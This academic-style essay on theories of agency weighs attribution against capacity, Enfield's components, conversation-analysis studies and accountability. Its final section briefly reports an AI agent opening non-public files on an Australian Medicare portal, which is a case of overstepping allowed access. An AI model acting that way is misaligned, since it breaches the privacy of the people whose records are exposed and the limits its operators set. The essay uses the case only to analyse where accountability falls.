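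*A Life of Its Own* (2026) found a similar gap between treatment and belief among people who had configured their own AI companions. One woman set up a mechanism that monitored events and reported them to her companion, so she knew where some of its remarks came from. She said she knew AI had no consciousness, but that her companion felt more like a being with a soul. People can therefore treat a machine as an agent without being mistaken about how it works. But if users like her can separate how they experience a companion from what they believe it to be, a theory of agency should too.

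### Can one use the parts and deny the property?

Timaite and Castelle deny that agency is a property of individuals, yet half of their grid consists of capacities, which individuals ordinarily have. The grid itself is easy to defend, because they use it to find out what other writers assume and say they do not aim to describe how flexible any particular agent is. A historian can likewise list the powers that villagers attributed to witches without believing that anyone had those powers.

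Elsewhere, however, they describe the world in the same terms. They adopt Enfield and Kockelman's account of agency as their own and call it more culturally universal than its rivals. That is an odd reason for admirers of Ahearn to recommend it, since Ahearn wanted to study particular times and places. They also agree with Kockelman that current language models are deficient in both flexibility and accountability. Kockelman's reason is that a model has access to the words around a word but little or no access to what those words refer to. They also think it would be strange, or at least inconsequential, to blame a model that can't learn from the experience.

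Whether a model can learn from blame is a fact about the model. On a purely attributional view, such facts could explain why people hesitate to call a model an agent, but they couldn't make people right to hesitate. The model would become an agent if everyone began to treat it as one, however little it had learned from blame.

Timaite and Castelle could avoid the inconsistency by claiming only that agency requires both flexibility, which an individual or a group really has, and accountability, which is a status other people confer. An airline pilot similarly needs both skill and a licence, and gaining or losing the licence does not change her skill. This weaker view would preserve their criticism of definitions that omit accountability, but not their claim that agency is nothing more than an attribution.

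Timaite and Castelle call their own conception "relational", a word that hides this choice. A key can open one lock and not another, so its ability to open doors depends on its relation to something outside it, but not on anyone attributing that ability to it. A cyclist's ability to signal depends on other people knowing the convention, yet whether her signal works is also a matter of fact. Timaite and Castelle give good reasons to think that agency depends on relations, but those reasons are not enough to show that it depends on attribution.

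### Control without an audience

The weakened view accepts the main objection to the attribution view, which is that what a system can control does not depend on anyone's opinion. When California revokes permission for self-driving cars, the cars may no longer operate on its roads, but their software can steer as well as it could the day before. Similarly, bacteria swam towards food for billions of years before anyone existed to call them agents.

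Several recent works support this objection. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a widely used definition that requires an agent to set its own boundaries instead of having an observer draw them, to have standards that come from its own conditions of existence, and to actively regulate its exchanges with its environment. An undiscovered bacterium could meet all three conditions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that judging agency only by outward behaviour risks confusing it with mimicry, and argues that we have to consider the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Even Due, who thinks agency belongs to situations and not to individuals, holds that producing an action does not require a human to be present. He thinks researchers could in principle study two machines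 taking turns and producing recognisable actions with nobody else there.

The best reply is that controlling a movement is not enough to make it an action. Closing one eye may be a wink or a twitch. Pelikan and colleagues argue that a movement becomes a particular action only when someone else recognises it as relevant and meaningful, and that the other person may dispute this interpretation. Many actions do depend on other people in this way. Niklas could not have exchanged greetings with Cozmo without answering it, and nobody can buy a house or resign from a job unless others recognise that certain words have that effect. If this reply is right, we can measure a system's control to learn which movements it can produce, but not which actions it can perform.

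The reply is convincing for greetings and resignations but not for actions in general. A hiker who falls into a ravine and climbs out has done something, even if she is alone and never tells anyone. Supporters of the attribution view could say that she recognises her own action, or that others would recognise it if they saw it. But she can recognise her climb only because she has already made it. And if it is enough that others *would* recognise the climb, they must be responding to something about it, which is what people who believe in capacities wanted to describe.

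A related difficulty is who does the attributing. Attributing agency is itself an act, so whoever does it must already be an agent. If she is an agent only because others attributed agency to her, the same question arises about them. A defender can answer that members of a community grant the status to one another, and that adults gradually extend it to children, much as a currency has value because everyone accepts it from everyone else. This explains how the status can continue without a first official to confer it. But just as people must be able to exchange things before they can accept a currency, members of a community must be able to respond to one another before they can confer any status.

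The case for attribution is stronger when we ask where one agent ends and another begins. In the prank on Selma, we could describe the agent as Cozmo, as Oskar, or as the two together, and we could also include the designers who programmed the robot. A bacterium maintains its own membrane, but nothing in the robot settles whether the phone app is part of it. An observer has to choose where to draw the boundary, and her choice affects how much control "the agent" has. Once she has chosen, though, the amount of control no longer depends on her. Cozmo alone could not have decided to tease Selma about her name, but Cozmo and Oskar together could.

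## Whether the components come apart in practice

When Oskar made the robot Cozmo say his sister Selma's name, he chose the word and Cozmo produced the sound. If the joke had upset Selma, she would presumably have blamed Oskar. Researchers have described similar divisions among people in kitchens, government offices and gambling games, where one person may decide on an action, another carry it out and a third answer for it. These cases are good evidence that several people can share the agency behind one action. But a critic of the single scale needs to show that the components vary independently from one individual to another, and the cases are much weaker evidence for that.

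### Three roles in one action

Goffman's roles of animator, author and principal, set out in *Forms of Talk* (1981), originally described speech. When a press officer reads out a minister's statement, she is the animator, the colleague who wrote it is the author, and the minister is the principal because the statement commits him to a position. In casual conversation, one person usually has all three roles.

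In "Distribution of Agency", the second chapter of Enfield and Kockelman's book, Enfield extends these roles from speech to other actions. The animator controls the action, the author composes it, and the principal is the person others evaluate. The three roles don't fully match the six parts, since none corresponds to subprehension, and "principal" doesn't distinguish someone with a right to act from someone with a duty to act. Studies that use the roles can therefore show most about control, composition and evaluation.

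Enfield, in *Recruitments in Lao*, gives a nearly pure example from a village house. A young girl is on her way to a nearby house to check on a sleeping baby. The baby's grandmother wants the girl to bring the baby back if it is awake, so she tells her daughter, the baby's mother, what to call out. The daughter shouts almost the same words. The grandmother is the author and the daughter is the animator, though the daughter also adds a particle that Enfield translates as "y'hear!" and could have refused to shout at all. The principal is harder to identify, because the girl could reasonably complain to either woman if she didn't want to carry the baby back.

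### Deciding who will act

Most requests assign the roles in advance. Someone who says "pass the salt" makes the listener the animator and usually remains the author, and possibly the principal. In *Grammar and social agency* (2016), Rossi and Zinken study sentences that leave the animator open, using Italian *bisogna* or Polish *trzeba* ("it is necessary to"). The speaker says that a task needs doing but not who should do it. Since this is a statement and not a command or a question, listeners also have more freedom in how they respond. Rossi and Zinken explain that speakers use such sentences to get someone else to act, to justify what they are about to do themselves, or both at once.

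In the first of three filmed episodes, Sergio is dyeing Greta's hair in a kitchen with Dino present. Greta feels something on her forehead, and Sergio finds that dye has run down and stuck some hair to it. He apologises and says that it is also necessary to wipe the dye off. His hand moves towards the table, possibly for kitchen paper, but he hesitates and looks at Dino. Sergio has dye on his hands, and Dino has already helped him more than once. Dino says "I'll do it", but Greta gets to the paper first and wipes her own forehead.

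Sergio designed the action in the sense that he said what had to happen, and Greta carried it out. Sergio avoided doing the wiping himself, but he was hardly shirking, because his hands would probably have made the mess worse. He had apologised for the spill and so accepted responsibility for it, but nobody expected him to answer for the wiping. Even composition was divided, since Sergio set the task but Greta chose how to move her hand. Rossi and Zinken mention rights over one's own body among the considerations that settle such cases. If Dino gave way to Greta because of such a right, an entitlement helped determine who exercised control.

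The second episode takes place at a Polish family's lunch. Ilona, the mother, looks over the table, says "you know what, juice", and reaches for the jug. She gets as far as "it is necessary" when Jacek, the father, says he will pour it right away. Ilona finishes her sentence with "to take", accepts his offer and puts the jug down. Meanwhile, Jacek begins to give way and asks whether she will pour, but then he repeats his offer and she tells him to go ahead. He says it will be more convenient for him and fills everyone's glass.

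Ilona raised the task and Jacek carried it out, but they designed the action together. Jacek worked out what she wanted from a single noun and her hand on the jug, and he was the first to mention pouring, before she had finished saying what was necessary. Neither avoided the task, since both were willing to pour and each briefly gave way to the other.

In the third episode, two Italians, Michele and Remo, both try to avoid washing a soup ladle. They need something to pour tea with, and Michele finds the ladle in a dirty pot in the sink. Remo says that it would be necessary to wash it. While Michele shakes the ladle and lifts it out, Remo walks to the kitchen door. Michele asks, "do you want to do it?" Remo says "sorry?" and, when Michele repeats the question, replies that he has something to do, which leaves Michele to wash the ladle.

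In the kitchen, Remo said what had to be done but avoided doing it, and Michele did it. Remo had stated a duty that belonged to nobody in particular, so for a few seconds he could walk away without explaining himself. He became open to evaluation only when Michele offered him the duty by asking, because he then needed a reason to decline it. Rossi and Zinken call his excuse "rather opaque", but it was good enough.

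Obligation and evaluation separate differently in board games. In *Rule talk*, Zinken, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) analysed recordings of players who spoke various European languages. After someone broke a rule, another player would enforce proper play and then state the rule impersonally, for example, "It's not allowed to do this". Everyone at the table has a duty to follow the rule, but only the player who broke it is corrected.

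### Rank and delegation

In his earlier work on requests in Lao, Enfield lists five ways in which getting someone to help differs from using a tool. Unlike an axe, a neighbour who is asked to chop wood wants to help, may ask for a favour later, may share the goal, may refuse or do the job differently, and may want to know what the wood is for. Because the neighbour decides how to chop and can demand reasons, he takes on more than the animator's role, and the components are much harder to separate in his case than in a toy robot's.

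Enfield's *Recruitments in Lao* samples twelve video recordings, totalling 2 hours and 46 minutes, of relatives, friends and neighbours in homes and villages in Vientiane. He identified 222 "recruitments", in which something one person says or does calls for another's help. In one, someone asks a girl to bring two tray tables. The girl turns to her younger sibling, points at the tables with her eyes and says "go get them". The sibling fetches them. The first speaker has the goal, the sibling does the carrying, and the girl fulfils a duty to the speaker by using her right to command her sibling.

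Lao families rank their members by a system based on sibling birth order. In the 202 cases where Enfield could determine relative rank, people sought help from someone below them in 123, someone above them in 41 and an equal in 38. Enfield attributes this partly to strongly unequal rights and duties, since higher-ranked people can expect help and lower-ranked people ought to give it.

This is close to the evidence that Enfield called for in his comment on Kockelman's article, because it shows the components following a regular social pattern. But a defender of the single scale can also use it. The eldest person in the room can fetch the tables herself or have someone else fetch them, whereas the youngest can only fetch them herself. On that description, the eldest has more agency. Anyone who denies this would have to say that the youngest person's duties also count towards her agency, which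 is a separate dispute.

Helpers sometimes act before anyone asks. In another of Enfield's examples, a man carrying a full basket of laundry up a steep staircase reaches a safety gate that is nearly shut. Someone sitting at the top sees that his hands are full and holds the gate open. The helper designs and carries out the action, and the man contributes only the need for it. One person can therefore have a goal while another controls and composes the action that serves it, although having a goal is not one of the six parts. In the recordings, Enfield counted only three cases of someone responding to another person's visible difficulty in this way, compared with 118 requests for a service, such as turning off a water pump.

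### Answering for an action

Outsiders often can't tell who in a government office made a decision. Bernstein (2017), in *Agency in State Agencies*, traces one administrative process and argues that bureaucracies do contain agents, and that agency there alternates between individual and collective. Suppose an inspector drafts a rule about storing fireworks, three colleagues revise it, and their director signs it. Agency is individual when the inspector writes the draft, collective when the colleagues revise it, and individual again when the director decides whether to sign.

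Who answers for the rule depends on the setting. Bernstein describes litigation as a "scaffolding" that makes some kinds of accountability possible and restricts others. A court might ask whether the office followed the correct procedure but not which of the inspector's colleagues wrote a foolish sentence, while the inspector's manager might ask only about the sentence. Bernstein and Rodriguez, in *The Accountable Bureaucrat*, interviewed officials from numerous agencies and argue that everyday administrative practices support a kind of accountability that elections alone cannot achieve. The officials' accountability varies between settings even though their control over the rule and their part in writing it stay the same.

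Bernstein goes further and suggests that accountability may lie in the ways a particular setting provides for assigning responsibility, rather than in the relation between an actor and an action. This is close to the attribution view, but applies only to accountability. Accountability can be separate from control even if this suggestion is wrong. There may be a fact about who was responsible for the foolish sentence, but a court may have no procedure for asking who it was.

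Responsibility can also be in question when only one person is involved in a movement. Parry (2017), in *Distribution of agency across body and self*, considers agency at this smaller scale. Physiotherapy after a stroke is a clear example. Suppose a therapist asks a patient to straighten his knee, and the leg doesn't move. The therapist could take this to mean that the patient isn't trying or won't cooperate, and the patient could take it to mean that the treatment has failed. *The interactional management of patients' physical incompetence* draws on a close analysis of filmed treatment sessions to describe how patients and therapists limit these implications. The patient may know exactly which movement he wants to make, but he lacks control over it, and the question of blame still arises.

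Stroke patients are more informative than Remo and Michele in one respect, because a stroke damages a person's abilities and doesn't merely change his role. But an analysis of how people handle failure doesn't measure how much control, planning or foresight each patient has left. For *Communication between stroke patients and physiotherapists*, researchers filmed 74 sessions with 21 patients and ten therapists in four English hospitals. All the patients could speak and understand at least short sentences. Choosing such patients was sensible in a study of communication, but it left out people whose strokes had taken away most of their language along with their movement. A sample like this can make abilities look more separable than they are among stroke patients in general.

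In the Laotian city of Luang Prabang, men gamble on pétanque, a game similar to bowls. Opponents and spectators try to distract a player by shouting, standing too close or offering him bets. Players call this *saj jaa*, literally "to apply medicine". In *Disrupting Agents, Distributing Agency*, Zuckerman (2017) recounts how his teammate Bii was about to shoot when a spectator named Can walked onto the court, raised his arms and screamed. Bii missed and glared at Can, and two onlookers acted out how he had flinched. Zuckerman had filmed the game, but he couldn't see Bii flinch no matter how often he watched the recording.

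Everyone held Can responsible for the miss. Zuckerman, too, thinks such a loud and well-timed scream probably had some effect. But Bii only just missed, and nobody can know whether he would have succeeded without it.

Players care how others explain a miss, because people value a "cool-hearted" man whom medicine doesn't affect. In another game, Taa missed a shot after his opponent Phuumii tried to distract him with a bet. Taa cried "Oh!" to nobody in particular and kept his eyes on the balls, while Phuumii shouted and pointed at the target. Taa hit with his next throw and said he had been afraid of hitting the little marker ball. By ignoring Phuumii, Taa implied that the earlier miss was his own fault, which made him look somewhat less accurate but protected his reputation for self-control. Later Phuumii shouted and missed a shot himself, and a spectator called out that he had taken his own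 medicine.

Zuckerman concludes that researchers should study how people distribute agency through their responses to events, instead of treating its distribution as a fixed fact. His films show that people can decide who is accountable for a miss without knowing what caused it. They don't show that accountability and control fell to different people. To establish that, we would need to know how much control Bii lost when Can screamed, and we can't tell that from the recording. If the scream did make Bii miss, the spectators were right to blame Can.

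### Roles and capacities

Remo could have washed the ladle. He had working hands and knew how, and a minute later he and Michele might have swapped roles over the teapot. Two people with the same level of every component can still divide a task, as two equally good cooks do when one makes the soup and the other the dessert. Someone who believes in a single scale can therefore accept all of these episodes, and say that each person has some overall amount of agency and the films show how people used it on one occasion.

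The kitchen negotiations took place only because several people had the necessary abilities. If Greta had been unable to reach the paper and Dino had been unable to wipe a forehead, no one would have competed for the job. An infant might have been present throughout without becoming a candidate. We can't tell from these recordings whether an infant, or a dog, has less of every component of agency or only of some.

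A few of the episodes do depend on differences between individuals. In one of Enfield's Lao recordings, a foreman calls his workmen to lunch, thinks they may not have heard him, and asks an elderly man with a louder voice to call them. The foreman is at least as able to decide when lunch should be, but the old man has more control over whether the workmen hear about it. This is a real but very small difference in one component, and it comes only from the loudness of their voices. A defender of the single scale would hardly claim that a person's overall agency predicts that.

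The studies also don't show how often the components separate. Rossi and Zinken selected three episodes in which people had to work out who would act, and they point out that in other cases the responsibility clearly falls on one person. Zuckerman likewise analyses a few moments in detail. Enfield counted more systematically, but only situations in which one person might help another, so all 222 of his cases involve at least two people and leave out everything people did entirely by themselves. He illustrates delegation with two examples but doesn't count how often it happened. One can calculate from his figures how often people sought help from someone of lower rank, but not what share of all actions have different people as author and animator.

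### A stronger test

To find out how often different people fill the roles, researchers could take a random sample of everything people do in a set of recordings, including what they do alone. Two coders working independently would mark who decided on each action, who carried it out, and whom others praised, blamed or asked for reasons. The juice episode suggests that the coders would sometimes disagree about who decided on an action, so the researchers would have to report how often this happened. Enfield's Lao chapter belongs to a project that compares eight languages from five continents. Sampling all actions from recordings in that range of languages could show whether some communities divide the roles between people more often than others.

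A test of capacities would have to compare individuals. Researchers could give each participant one task for control, such as stopping a movement on a signal, one for composition, such as finding a way round an unfamiliar obstacle, and one for subprehension, such as predicting how a stranger will respond to an odd request. If one stroke patient did badly on the control task and well on the subprehension task, the subprehension task might simply be easier. But a difference in difficulty couldn't explain both that result and a second patient with the opposite pattern. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation. It would show that control and subprehension can separate in actual people, though researchers would need many more participants to find out how often this happens.

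Evaluation requires a different method, because it depends on what other people think. Researchers could ask pétanque players to make several hundred throws each, with heckling during a random half of them. The difference between a player's two success rates would show how much control he loses when heckled. Spectators who didn't know these results could then watch some of his heckled misses and say how much they blamed him and how much the heckler. If they excused a player whom heckling barely affects as readily as one who misses twice as often because of it, the experiment would show that their blame didn't depend on how much control the player lost, which Zuckerman's films could not show.

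## Whether accountability is part of agency

Suppose researchers ran the pétanque experiment and found that spectators' blame did not depend on how much control a heckled player lost. A follower of Enfield could conclude that control and accountability are separate components of agency. A critic could conclude that control was part of the player's agency and that blame was only the spectators' reaction. Both conclusions fit the result, so more data of this kind won't settle whether accountability is part of agency.

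### Which comes first

The owner of a parked bicycle blames a man who kicks it over, but not a gust of wind that knocks it over, because the man did something and the wind, in the relevant sense, did not. He is open to blame because he is an agent. But if being open to blame were part of what made him an agent, she would be saying that he is open to blame partly because he is open to blame. Accountability therefore seems to follow from agency, in which case it can't be part of it.

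In *Agency*, the political theorist Sharon Krause (2017) also puts agency before accountability. She points out that Hurricane Katrina caused great misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds the hurricane accountable. Unlike hurricanes, agents can respond to ideas about what ought to be, and their agency is the source of their accountability. The same order appears in Enfield and Kockelman's own book, where Bernstein describes accountability as "the ascription of responsibility for exercising agency". Someone presumably must exercise agency before others can ascribe responsibility for it.

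The objection shows that some condition must be met before we can reasonably hold anyone accountable, but not that this condition is the whole of agency. Accountability could depend on it and still be part of agency, just as a roof rests on walls and is still part of the house. Enfield could say that the owner blames the man because he is flexible, in that he controlled his leg and could foresee that she would mind. Flexibility and accountability would then make up agency together, without circularity.

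The drawback of this answer is that flexibility alone justifies the blame. We know what a roof adds to four walls, but it is less clear what we gain by using "agency" for the man's abilities and the owner's anger together, when we already have words for each.

### What rights and duties make possible

One answer is that rights and duties change what a person can do. In many countries, only an authorised official can marry a couple. A friend may recite the words better than the registrar does, but the couple still won't be married. If the registrar loses her authority, she can't marry anyone either, although her body and mind haven't changed. If agency is the capacity to act, and marrying people is an act, she seems to have lost some agency.

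But many things change what a person can do without being part of her agency. If a pianist's piano is destroyed in a fire, she can no longer play sonatas at home, but we would normally say that she has lost an instrument. Perhaps the registrar has likewise lost only a means of acting. The cases differ, however, because the pianist can't produce the sounds without her piano, while the unauthorised friend produces every sound that the registrar does but lacks other people's recognition.

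Krause calls such recognition "uptake". When she steps up to the lectern on the first day of class, she can begin the course only because her students understand what she is trying to do and respond accordingly. She holds that uptake is part of agency but treats accountability as a result of agency. The same distinction applies to the registrar, whose words take effect because the couple and the state treat them as effective. That doesn't settle whether anyone could blame the registrar for saying them. The example is therefore a good argument for including entitlement in agency, but not for including evaluation.

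A duty usually narrows what someone may do, but being able to take on a duty can widen it. Willem Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* notes that children can have legal rights and duties but generally lack the competence to enter into contracts or to answer for their actions as adults do. A fifteen-year-old girl with savings may understand a lease perfectly and still be unable to rent a flat, because a landlord won't hand over the keys to someone whom nobody can hold to the rent. This supports Enfield better than the registrar example does, but only up to a point. The girl lacks the power to bind herself. Duties themselves don't add to anyone's agency in the same way, since a man with three debts has hardly more agency than a man with one.

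In *Intersubjectivity is activity plus accountability*, Enfield and Sidnell (2024) make the most ambitious case for evaluation. Intersubjectivity is, roughly, the way people share a situation with one another. They argue that its uniquely human form takes more than shared knowledge or a shared perspective. It arises when people pursue a goal together and each person's contribution is visible to the others and open to their judgement. Their examples are two people sawing timber and two people weaving a mat. If one sawyer stops pulling, the other can feel it at once and is entitled to ask why.

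They also argue that some form of intersubjectivity had to exist before language could evolve, and that language then transformed it by letting people describe what someone had done, draw inferences from the description and talk about their own talk. In their view, social accountability rests on this transformed intersubjectivity and is "the bedrock of society". *The Concept of Action*, an earlier book by Enfield and Sidnell, describes human behaviour as shaped under "a tyranny of social accountability".

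If they are right, two people can't saw a log together in the way humans do unless each can call the other to account. Evaluation would then help make the activity possible, not just follow it. But this is a claim about what people do together, and it doesn't imply that a woman sawing a smaller log by herself exercises less agency than the pair. Accountability also shapes nearly everything people do, but that doesn't make it part of agency, because something can shape an activity without being part of it.

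Like the attribution view's point about greetings and resignations, the reply to the priority objection therefore works only for actions that depend on other people's recognition.

### Three conditions, none of them social

Some accounts leave accountability out from the start. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde wanted a definition that scientists could apply to anything from a cell to a robot. They complained that many existing definitions depend on terms such as "perceiving", "acting" and "goal", which need defining as much as "agent" does. Even an undiscovered bacterium could meet the three conditions in their definition.

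The first is individuality, which means that an agent has to separate itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A living cell does this by continually producing the membrane that divides it from everything else. A desk, a lamp and a computer don't do this, and they make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them.

An agent must also be the active source of some of its dealings with the environment, which Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses very little of its own and is still flying somewhere. They also considered statistical measures of influence. These would struggle to distinguish a person diving into the sea from one falling off the cliff, since gravity dominates almost the whole descent in both cases. They settled on the idea that an agent can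 change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*)

Here *S* is the agent's state, *E* is the environment's state, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent's and the environment's rates of change each depend on both states. The third is asymmetrical because the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, *p*, during a period *T*. The diver does this when she tenses her legs and jumps. She then falls like anyone else, but her own movement changed the conditions from standing on a rock to falling through the air.

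The last condition is normativity, meaning that the agent regulates its interactions according to some norm and can therefore fail. Unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the laws of physics, a bacterium can fail to reach food. The norm must come from the agent's own organisation, as a bacterium's need for food does.

They test the conditions on five interactions:

| Interaction | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
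|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Water passing through a cell's membrane by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Tremors in a person with Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row describes an interaction, not a whole being. The tremor is like a spasm that jerks a man's arm. The kitten becomes the agent when it crawls towards its mother by itself.

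Barandiaran and colleagues hold that each of the three conditions is necessary for agency, so combining them is more like multiplying than adding. If we write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", adding would give the kitten and the tremor 2 out of 3 and the gas 0. Multiplying gives 1 for the bacterium and 0 for everything else in the table. Although the kitten being warmed meets two of the conditions, it is not the agent of that interaction at all.

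A threshold like this allows for degrees. Barandiaran and colleagues say that normativity can be stronger or weaker. A visa, for example, may require both savings and a clean criminal record. Savings come in degrees, but no amount of money makes up for a conviction. Once a system crosses the threshold, its agency can also become more complex in space and time. A bacterium detects only whether a chemical is getting stronger or weaker, not its own position. Honeybees may find their way home by restoring a remembered series of views, and humans can think about distant places and years in the abstract.

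The conditions also depend on one another more closely than Enfield's components do. Asymmetry and normativity make no sense without an individual that has them. Di Paolo, Lawler and Vaccari (2023), in *Toward an Enactive Conception of Productive Practices*, stress that agency consists in the "synthesis" of the three conditions, not a list of them, since other systems may meet one or two. They also expect more complex forms of agency, such as social and linguistic agency, to require further conditions.

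Di Paolo and colleagues apply the idea to things that people make. The Khasi people of north-east India build bridges by guiding the aerial roots of living trees across streams. They place stones on the roots to create tension, and the roots thicken where they need to be strong. The finished bridge keeps renewing itself and can last for hundreds of years. Di Paolo and colleagues hold that the bridge meets the conditions for agency. Lime mortar does not, although it is very active while it is being made, when burnt limestone reacts with water and gives off heat for hours. The builders have to adapt to both materials, but only the tree regulates its own growth to stay alive.

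If a root bridge gave way, people might ask the villager who was supposed to look after it for an explanation, but they wouldn't ask the bridge. Di Paolo and colleagues thus attribute agency to something with no accountability. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still follows this approach, tracing agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

The existence of simple agents counts heavily against making accountability a requirement for agency, but not against making it a component. If accountability were a fourth joint condition, bacteria, trees and cats would no longer be agents. Someone who holds the multi-component view can include accountability without excluding any of them, because a bacterium would score zero on that component.

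The philosophers who leave out accountability don't agree on what agency consists of. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as internal control*, hold that an entity has agency if its internal organisation gives it some control over its own processes and behaviour. It can have the maximum amount even if it moves at random or behaves in ways that are bad for it, provided that nothing outside guides it. "Agency means doing what you want, not what you should," they write. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably not count random movement as agency, for the same reason that they don't count the tremor. If outside guidance lowers agency, as Babcock and McShea's view suggests, a duty imposed by other people might reduce an agent's agency, whereas Enfield lists such a duty as part of agency.

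### Cats, newborns and tiger keepers

O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, compares a hungry cat with a hungry child. The cat stalks a pigeon until she notices a large dog nearby, then retreats to lie in the sun and waits to see whether it will leave. The child reaches for an apple, and her friend frowns. The child realises that the apple belongs to her friend, thinks it would be wrong to take it, and decides not to. Both adjust what they do to what they learn, but only the child sees herself as open to criticism.

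O'Brien thinks a useful category of intentional agents can include them both. She argues that philosophers already rely on such a category whenever they ask what makes an agent morally responsible, because the question presupposes that some agents aren't. She is more doubtful about bees. If a bee kept flying at nectar behind a barrier no matter how much evidence it had that it couldn't get through, it would lack the flexibility she expects of an intentional agent. So she sets a lower limit on agency without mentioning accountability, even though her account is more demanding than Barandiaran's.

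Enfield can accept the cat as an agent with plenty of control and almost no accountability. People scold cats but don't expect them to explain themselves. To find out whether accountability contributes to agency, we need to compare two agents who are equally flexible and differ only in how far others can hold them to account.

A diplomat with immunity from prosecution generally doesn't have to answer to the local courts, while an equally capable neighbour without immunity does. Few people would conclude that the neighbour has more agency. A dictator whom nobody dares to criticise is an even clearer case. He is unaccountable, but it would be strange to say that he therefore has less agency than he would if his subjects could demand his reasons. We normally say that he has too much power and too little accountability, which treats them as two things.

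A defender could answer that a profile has no total, so nobody has to say that the dictator has less agency overall. That is true, but if being highly accountable doesn't add to an agent's agency even when everything else is equal, we need another reason to include accountability in a profile of agency rather than in a separate description of the agent's social position.

Newborns raise the same difficulty in reverse. Fourie points out that they are already persons in law and can hold rights. A baby who inherits a house has a legal right that the baby in the next cot lacks, but it is hard to believe that she has more agency. Enfield might say that an entitlement in his sense is a right to *do* something, and that this one means little until she can exercise it. But then an entitlement contributes to agency only in combination with flexibility, not separately.

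The law can also make adults answer for events they did not control. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the damage it does, which means that, with few exceptions, she is liable even if she took every reasonable precaution. If a burglar breaks the lock while the keeper is asleep and the tiger mauls a passer-by, she may have to pay compensation.

One could reply that the keeper chose to keep a tiger, so her liability comes from something she controlled. But she makes the same choice whether or not the tiger escapes, and she owes nothing if it doesn't. Strict liability also probably isn't accountability in Enfield's sense, because the keeper's reasons don't affect whether she pays. Timaite and Castelle could say that the court makes her pay without asking her to answer for what she did.

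Even so, the cat and the tiger keeper show that control and accountability can each be present without the other. We would expect this if they were separate components of agency, but also if accountability were not part of agency at all. Components of one thing should be separable, but something must also connect them, or else a person's height could be a component of her agency too.

### Answering for more than we meant

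Krause tries to keep agency and accountability connected by broadening both. Most liberal and democratic theorists, she says, identify agency with intentional choice and control. She thinks agency requires both initiative and efficacy, meaning that an agent has to start something and also affect the world. That effect depends partly on how other people and things respond. People can therefore do more than they intended, and they may have to answer for all of it.

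Krause's oldest example is Oedipus, who killed his father and slept with his mother without knowing who they were. He is miserable because he still regards these deeds as his own. Her modern examples are a woman who unconsciously tightens her grip on her handbag as a young black man approaches, and a man who hears a woman suggest a good idea in a meeting and remembers it as another man's. Neither intends to discriminate, but she holds that they are still agents of racism and sexism.

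Krause has a political reason for saying so. Climate change and discrimination persist because many people contribute to them, mostly without intending to. If people were accountable only for what they intended and controlled, nobody would be accountable for much of the harm. Krause wants to blame unwitting contributors less severely than deliberate ones. Holding the unwitting accountable means asking them to acknowledge the wrong and act differently in future.

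This reason can't show that such harms are exercises of agency. Holding people accountable for their share of a city's pollution may be a good idea, but we could do so without changing the concept of agency, just as the law already makes the tiger keeper pay without treating the mauling as her act.

Krause's better argument is that other people's responses affect what someone is able to do. As a student, she raised funds door to door in an affluent white suburb of Boston. A black colleague, whom she calls David, came back late and strolled to the car. When the manager told him that he could at least have run, David replied that if he ran in that neighbourhood, people would think he had stolen a television. For a white colleague, running would have been a harmless way to save time, but for David, arousing suspicion would have been part of the act.

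On Enfield's list, David is highly exposed to evaluation, since the residents are ready to judge him and he may have to explain himself to the police. But this exposure leaves him fewer things he can safely do. It also requires unusually good subprehension, because he has to foresee suspicions that his colleagues never have to think about. If openness to evaluation counted as an amount of agency, David would have more agency because of the very thing that restricts him. It makes more sense to say that other people's judgements can increase a person's agency, as they did for the registrar, or reduce it, as they do for David.

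Krause also suggests that the ability to respond to norms might connect agency and accountability. She thinks this ability distinguishes an agent from a mere cause, and researchers have found it to varying degrees in some other animals. Someone can have it without being held to a norm. If her friend were out of the room, O'Brien's child could still see that taking the apple would be wrong. Even the castaway, who has no one to answer to, could work out what she would say to someone she had treated badly.

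Accountability thus involves both an ability to understand criticism, give reasons and change course, and a position in which other people actually demand reasons, grant rights and impose duties. The ability is a good candidate for a component of agency, at least in humans. It belongs to the individual and varies between people. We can also cite it to explain why it is reasonable to blame the man who kicked the bicycle, so the priority objection doesn't apply to it. There is little reason to count the position as a component, except in the institutional and joint actions that depend on it. Enfield's three headings mostly describe the position, but he also assumes the ability when he emphasizes giving reasons.

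### When software acts

In June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and in October the company answered to parliament. The software controlled whether the files opened, but the company had to explain what happened. People who agree on these facts can still describe them differently. Someone who follows Enfield can say that agency was distributed between the program and the firm. Someone who accepts the priority objection can say that the program acted and the firm was accountable for what it had built. Someone who applies the three conditions might deny that the program acted at all. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and a colleague used those conditions in 2025 to conclude that current language models are not agents.

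Lawmakers face the harder question of whether a program itself could ever be held accountable. Fourie thinks the debate has concentrated too much on moral agency, a very demanding standard because it depends on an agent's intentions and inner motivation. He separates it from legal agency, the ability of a legal person to create, change or end rights and duties through its actions, whether it intends to or not. Legal agency also differs from legal personhood, which is only the status of being able to hold rights and duties. A newborn who owns a house, for example, has legal personhood but can't sell the house.

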